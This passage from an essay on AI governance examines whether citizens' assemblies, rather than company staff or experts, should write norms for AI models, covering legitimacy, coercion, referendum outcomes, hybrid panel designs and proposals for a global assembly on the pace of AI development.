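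People outside a panel would defer to it, much as voters defer to elected representatives on most things. But voters can write to their representatives, heckle them and campaign against them between elections. A panel could give outsiders some of these opportunities. In a conversation published by Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, Audrey Tang, the country's first digital minister, advised OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba to combine assemblies with venues for people not chosen by the lottery. If the panel had to answer the outside arguments with the most support, people outside it would get reasons they could assess.

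### When a company makes the rules

All these objections compare a panel with elected representatives. But elected officials do not write the norms for AI models today, so a panel that took over part of that work would mostly replace company staff. Nobody outside Anthropic voted for the people who wrote Claude's constitution or can vote them out. A citizen panel could therefore have a better claim to write these norms than company staff do, even without a parliament's authority.

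Staff have some authority, though. The law lets a company design its products, managers can dismiss an employee who writes a bad rule, and a court can make the company pay for the harm it does. If a panel's rule on suicidal users turned out to be dangerous, its members would have left and the company could blame them. A developer should therefore stay legally responsible for every rule in its document, including those a panel imposed.

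A company also can't give a panel authority that the company itself doesn't have. It can give up its veto and sign a contract that binds it to the panel's decision on explicit fiction, but the tenant has no dealings with the company or the panel, so the company can't claim that he has agreed to anything. Only a public body that answers to the tenant could authorise a panel on his behalf.

The comparison with delegates applies again once legislators act. If a parliament passes a law on political persuasion by AI models, a company's panel has no right to overrule it. The danger is that a developer will cite its panel as proof that the public has already given its view and the law is unnecessary.

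### Coercion by a model

Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, ask why the people affected by a model, rather than experts on ethics, should choose its norms. One possible reason is that the results would be better, either because people may know what is good for them or because a large crowd may get nearer the truth, as Condorcet's jury theorem suggests. But experts can vote too, so the theorem supports a vote among experts as well. It also assumes that the question has a correct answer, while much of the case for asking the public rests on doubt about whether moral questions have one.

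The other reason would hold even if experts wrote better rules. Suppose an AI assistant refuses to buy meat for its user. Its makers can't justify the refusal by proving that eating meat is wrong, because reasonable people disagree and nobody knows how to settle it. Giving everyone a say is supposed to supply the missing justification. Steingrüber and Baum argue that this favours the public over experts only if four claims are true:

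1. A model's norms can coerce people.
2. The coercion would be unjustified.
3. A democratic procedure can justify it.
4. Experts have no way to prevent it.

They find problems with all four. A user who can easily switch to another assistant, or buy meat from a butcher, is no more coerced than a customer in a vegan supermarket. Coercion becomes a threat when one model is the standard way to shop, or when every model follows the same norms. Regulators could therefore prevent coercion by keeping models with different norms on the market, regardless of who writes the norms.

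Being able to choose between models protects users much better than it protects anyone else. A tenant can't make his landlord use a different chatbot, and a voter can't pick the model that a campaign uses to write leaflets. Competition may even leave them worse off, because a campaign that wants manipulative leaflets can look for the most permissive model. The argument for giving people a say is therefore strongest for rules that protect third parties.

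Experts might also justify a rule without knowing which moral view is right. Will MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord defend a method called maximising expected choiceworthiness, which weights each view by how likely it is to be true. Suppose experts give a 60 per cent chance to the view that refusing to write explicit fiction is slightly better than writing it, worth 1 point, and a 40 per cent chance to the view that refusing wrongs adults, worth −5. Writing the fiction counts as 0 on both views. The expected value of refusing is

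0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−5) = −1.4

so the model should write the fiction, although the likelier view is against it. The calculation is only as good as its numbers. If the experts changed −5 to −1, refusing would win by 0.2. Someone has to choose those numbers, and ordinary people may have as much right to do so as philosophers.

Democratic procedures have a similar problem. Before anyone can vote, somebody must decide who votes and how to count the votes, and people can reasonably reject those decisions too. Everyone may agree on so little that staff have to fill in most of the rule, and staff would then be imposing their own choices, which the vote was meant to prevent.

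Steingrüber and Baum conclude that experts and the public may each be insufficient alone. They suggest dividing the work more finely than by subject. For example, the public could list the reasons that bear on a case, and experts could add any the public had missed, before anyone decides how much weight each reason should get. In *Toward Representative AI Governance* (2026), Rose, who worked on public engagement at Meta, prefers a simpler split between public aims and expert means, much like Christiano's.

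### Whether people outside accept the result

Some governments have put a panel's proposals to a referendum, which shows whether people who weren't on the panel reached the same view.

| Proposal | Support on the panel | Support in the referendum |
|---|---|---|
| New voting system, British Columbia, 2005 | 95% | 57.7% (60% needed) |
| Same-sex marriage, Ireland, 2015 | 79% | 62% |
| Letting people become president at 21, Ireland, 2015 | 50% | 27% |
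| Changing the constitutional ban on abortion, Ireland, 2018 | 87% | 66% |

Support was 17 to 37 points lower among the public each time. The two Irish proposals of 2015 came from one convention of 66 citizens, 33 politicians and a chair, and the public voted on both on the same day. Voters approved one by a wide margin and rejected the other by a wider one, so the convention's backing can't have decided the vote for most of them. In British Columbia, the assembly's voting system went to a second referendum in 2009 and got only 39 per cent.

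These results suggest that voters judge a proposal largely on its merits. They are weaker evidence of whether people would obey a panel they disagreed with, because voters can overrule the panel in a referendum. Governments also choose which proposals reach the ballot.

Trust in government is even weaker evidence. Rose cites Tang's finding that Taiwan's reforms raised citizens' trust from 9 per cent in 2014 to 70 per cent in 2020. In those six years Taiwan also elected a different party and handled the start of a pandemic unusually well, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from public participation.

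A developer could test acceptance with a survey experiment. It would first ask people what they think of a rule, such as a ban on tailored political messages. Later it would tell them that the rule had passed or failed, and attribute the decision at random to company staff, experts, a citizen panel or a legislature. The most important answers would come from people who got the outcome they opposed. If they accept a panel's decision more readily than the same decision by staff, they see the panel as having some authority. If only people who got the outcome they wanted prefer the panel, they may just be pleased with the result. There are eight combinations of decision-maker and outcome. Telling 40 per cent acceptance from 50 per cent would take about 385 people in each, or 3,100 in total, which is a modest survey for a company with hundreds of millions of users.

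### Combining panels and delegates

Most real proposals keep both panels and delegates. Sutherland's *What Sortition Can and Cannot Do* describes views ranging from Fishkin's, who would limit randomly chosen bodies to advising and educating, to those of radicals who would let them do anything an elected chamber does. Sutherland would let them only vote on proposals, because a random panel's votes will be roughly proportional to the public's opinions, but its own proposals come from whichever members happen to speak up.

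| Design | The panel's job | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory panel | Make recommendations | Elected officials, or the company |
| Agenda-setting panel | Choose questions that delegates must answer | The delegates |
| Two chambers | Vote on laws alongside an elected chamber | Depends on how the chambers share power |
| Limits and review | Set limits beforehand and judge conduct afterwards | Officials, within the limits |
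| Regional panels | Agree a position and send delegates to a global meeting | The global meeting |

Advisory panels raise the fewest questions about authority because elected officials still make the decisions, but they are also the easiest to ignore. President Emmanuel Macron promised to pass on the proposals of France's Citizens' Convention on Climate unfiltered, then dropped or weakened many of them. The convention's members rated the government poorly.

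Taiwan's 2024 assembly on fraudulent online advertising had more success. According to Tang, the government texted 200,000 random numbers and chose 447 people to match the population. They met in groups of ten, where anyone with an idea had to convince the other nine before it went further. An AI model combined the proposals from the 44 groups into one package, which 85 per cent of the assembly agreed with and the rest said they could live with. Several parties in the legislature then backed it, and advertisements that impersonated people fell by 94 per cent within a year. This is the organiser's own account, and agreement may be easier to reach on fraud, which few people defend. The panel developed the proposals but relied on elected legislators for the authority to enact them.

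The two-chamber design comes from John Gastil and Erik Olin Wright, whose essay opens the collection *Legislature by Lot*. An AI company has no elected chamber to pair with a panel, but it could require both its staff and a panel to approve any change to contested rules. Either side could then block a change, so a bad rule would be hard to remove if one side liked it.

*What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* (2026) proposes tasks suited to an assembly that works slowly in a fast-moving field. In an emergency there may be no time to deliberate, so an assembly could decide beforehand what officials may do and assess afterwards whether they acted legitimately. A developer's panel might likewise decide in advance when staff may tighten a rule without consultation, such as after a new kind of misuse, and then review each occasion.

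Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) lists five options for public participation. In one, regional panels meet before a global summit and send public delegates or rapporteurs to it, which reintroduces individual representatives. Unlike most panel members, these delegates would have a group that chose them, gave them instructions and could question them on their return. The panel would have to stay in existence until then. Delegates could also repeat the referendum paradox if each cast a single vote for a divided region, so they should also report the size of the minority.

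A union or a disability organisation could use this arrangement without a summit. A panel of its members would set the terms, one experienced delegate would negotiate with the developer, and the panel would decide whether to accept the result. The delegate could still make a counter-offer on the spot, within limits the panel had set.

### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Landemore has published two plans for a worldwide version, a month apart. In August 2026, Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, called for a global constitution for AI in three stages:

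1. AI companies use their models to consult hundreds of millions of people, and produce a draft within months that shows where regions differ.
2. People from around the world discuss and correct the draft with each other online, with AI facilitators.
3. Local and national assemblies, ideally combined with referendums, feed into a global assembly that can ratify, amend or replace the text.

The speed of the first stage is plausible. Landemore notes that in 2025 Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in 159 countries in one week. She concedes that people who answer a chatbot may not represent humanity, but replies that early democratic constitutions excluded women and later generations corrected this without starting again. But those corrections took well over a century in some countries, and AI companies may revise their norms within months. She also cites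 an Economist investigation in which 25 leading models often expressed more extreme values than the average person in any of 88 countries, so the models might distort the answers when summarising them.

Her constitution would not be legally binding, which makes its lack of authorisation less serious. She compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments damage their reputations by ignoring.

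The September plan has a narrower aim. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay written with Tang, starts from a recent agreement between the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI that AI development should be paced, though neither could safely slow down alone. The essay compares their position to a stag hunt, a problem in game theory. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them hold their places, but any of them can leave and catch a hare alone. Everyone prefers a share of the stag, but a hunter who doubts that the others will stay will take the hare.

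Let the stag be worth S to each hunter and the hare H, and suppose each of n hunters trusts every other to stay with probability p, independently. Staying is the better choice if

pⁿ⁻¹ > H / S

If a hare is worth 60 per cent as much as a share of the stag, two hunters each need to be more than 60 per cent sure that the other will hunt the stag. With five hunters, each needs to be about 88 per cent sure of every other hunter. Each extra AI company therefore makes a slowdown more fragile, even if all of them want one.

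Landemore and Tang conclude that the companies and governments need assurance more than coercion. Independent evaluators inside each company could check whether it was keeping its word, but a rival government has little reason to trust evaluators whom the companies bring in and who apply the companies' risk thresholds. They therefore propose that a citizens' assembly serve as a witness everyone finds credible. It would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

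The stag hunt argument assumes that every player would rather wait if the others wait too. A company that expects a short lead to bring lasting dominance would rather race while the others wait, and proof that they were waiting would encourage it. An assembly would help in that case only if someone could enforce its decisions. It would also rely on the evaluators for its facts, because 100 ordinary people can't inspect a training run, but it could decide how much risk is acceptable and whether the evaluators' findings were reassuring enough.

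Independence from governments is a further problem. Only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States and 17% in China, so both governments would have to trust an assembly made up mostly of other countries' citizens. Chinese members might not feel free to contradict Beijing. If a public body must authorise the procedure, the obvious candidates are national governments and the United Nations, which those governments control. The August plan relies on governments for official standing, funding and a commitment to act. An assembly without government backing might be more credible to rivals but would have a weaker right to decide anything.

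Frazier (2026), in *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance*, introduces a 7 October interview with Tang by noting that demand for AI regulation has surged but that it remains unclear who should regulate. He argues that polls indicate only broadly how people would judge particular proposals. An assembly can produce a proposal, as Taiwan's did, but it can't settle who should regulate by appointing itself.

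In *Could a Global Citizens' Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, Patel and Wilson (2025) reported that a permanent global assembly was already taking shape, with climate change as its first subject. Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign, wants community assemblies and global deliberation to be central to international AI governance. DemocracyNext, which promotes citizens' assemblies, argued in 2025 for starting with towns and regions. Panels can gain authority more easily there, because a city council can convene one on how its own services use chatbots, commit to responding, and answer to the same residents at the next election.
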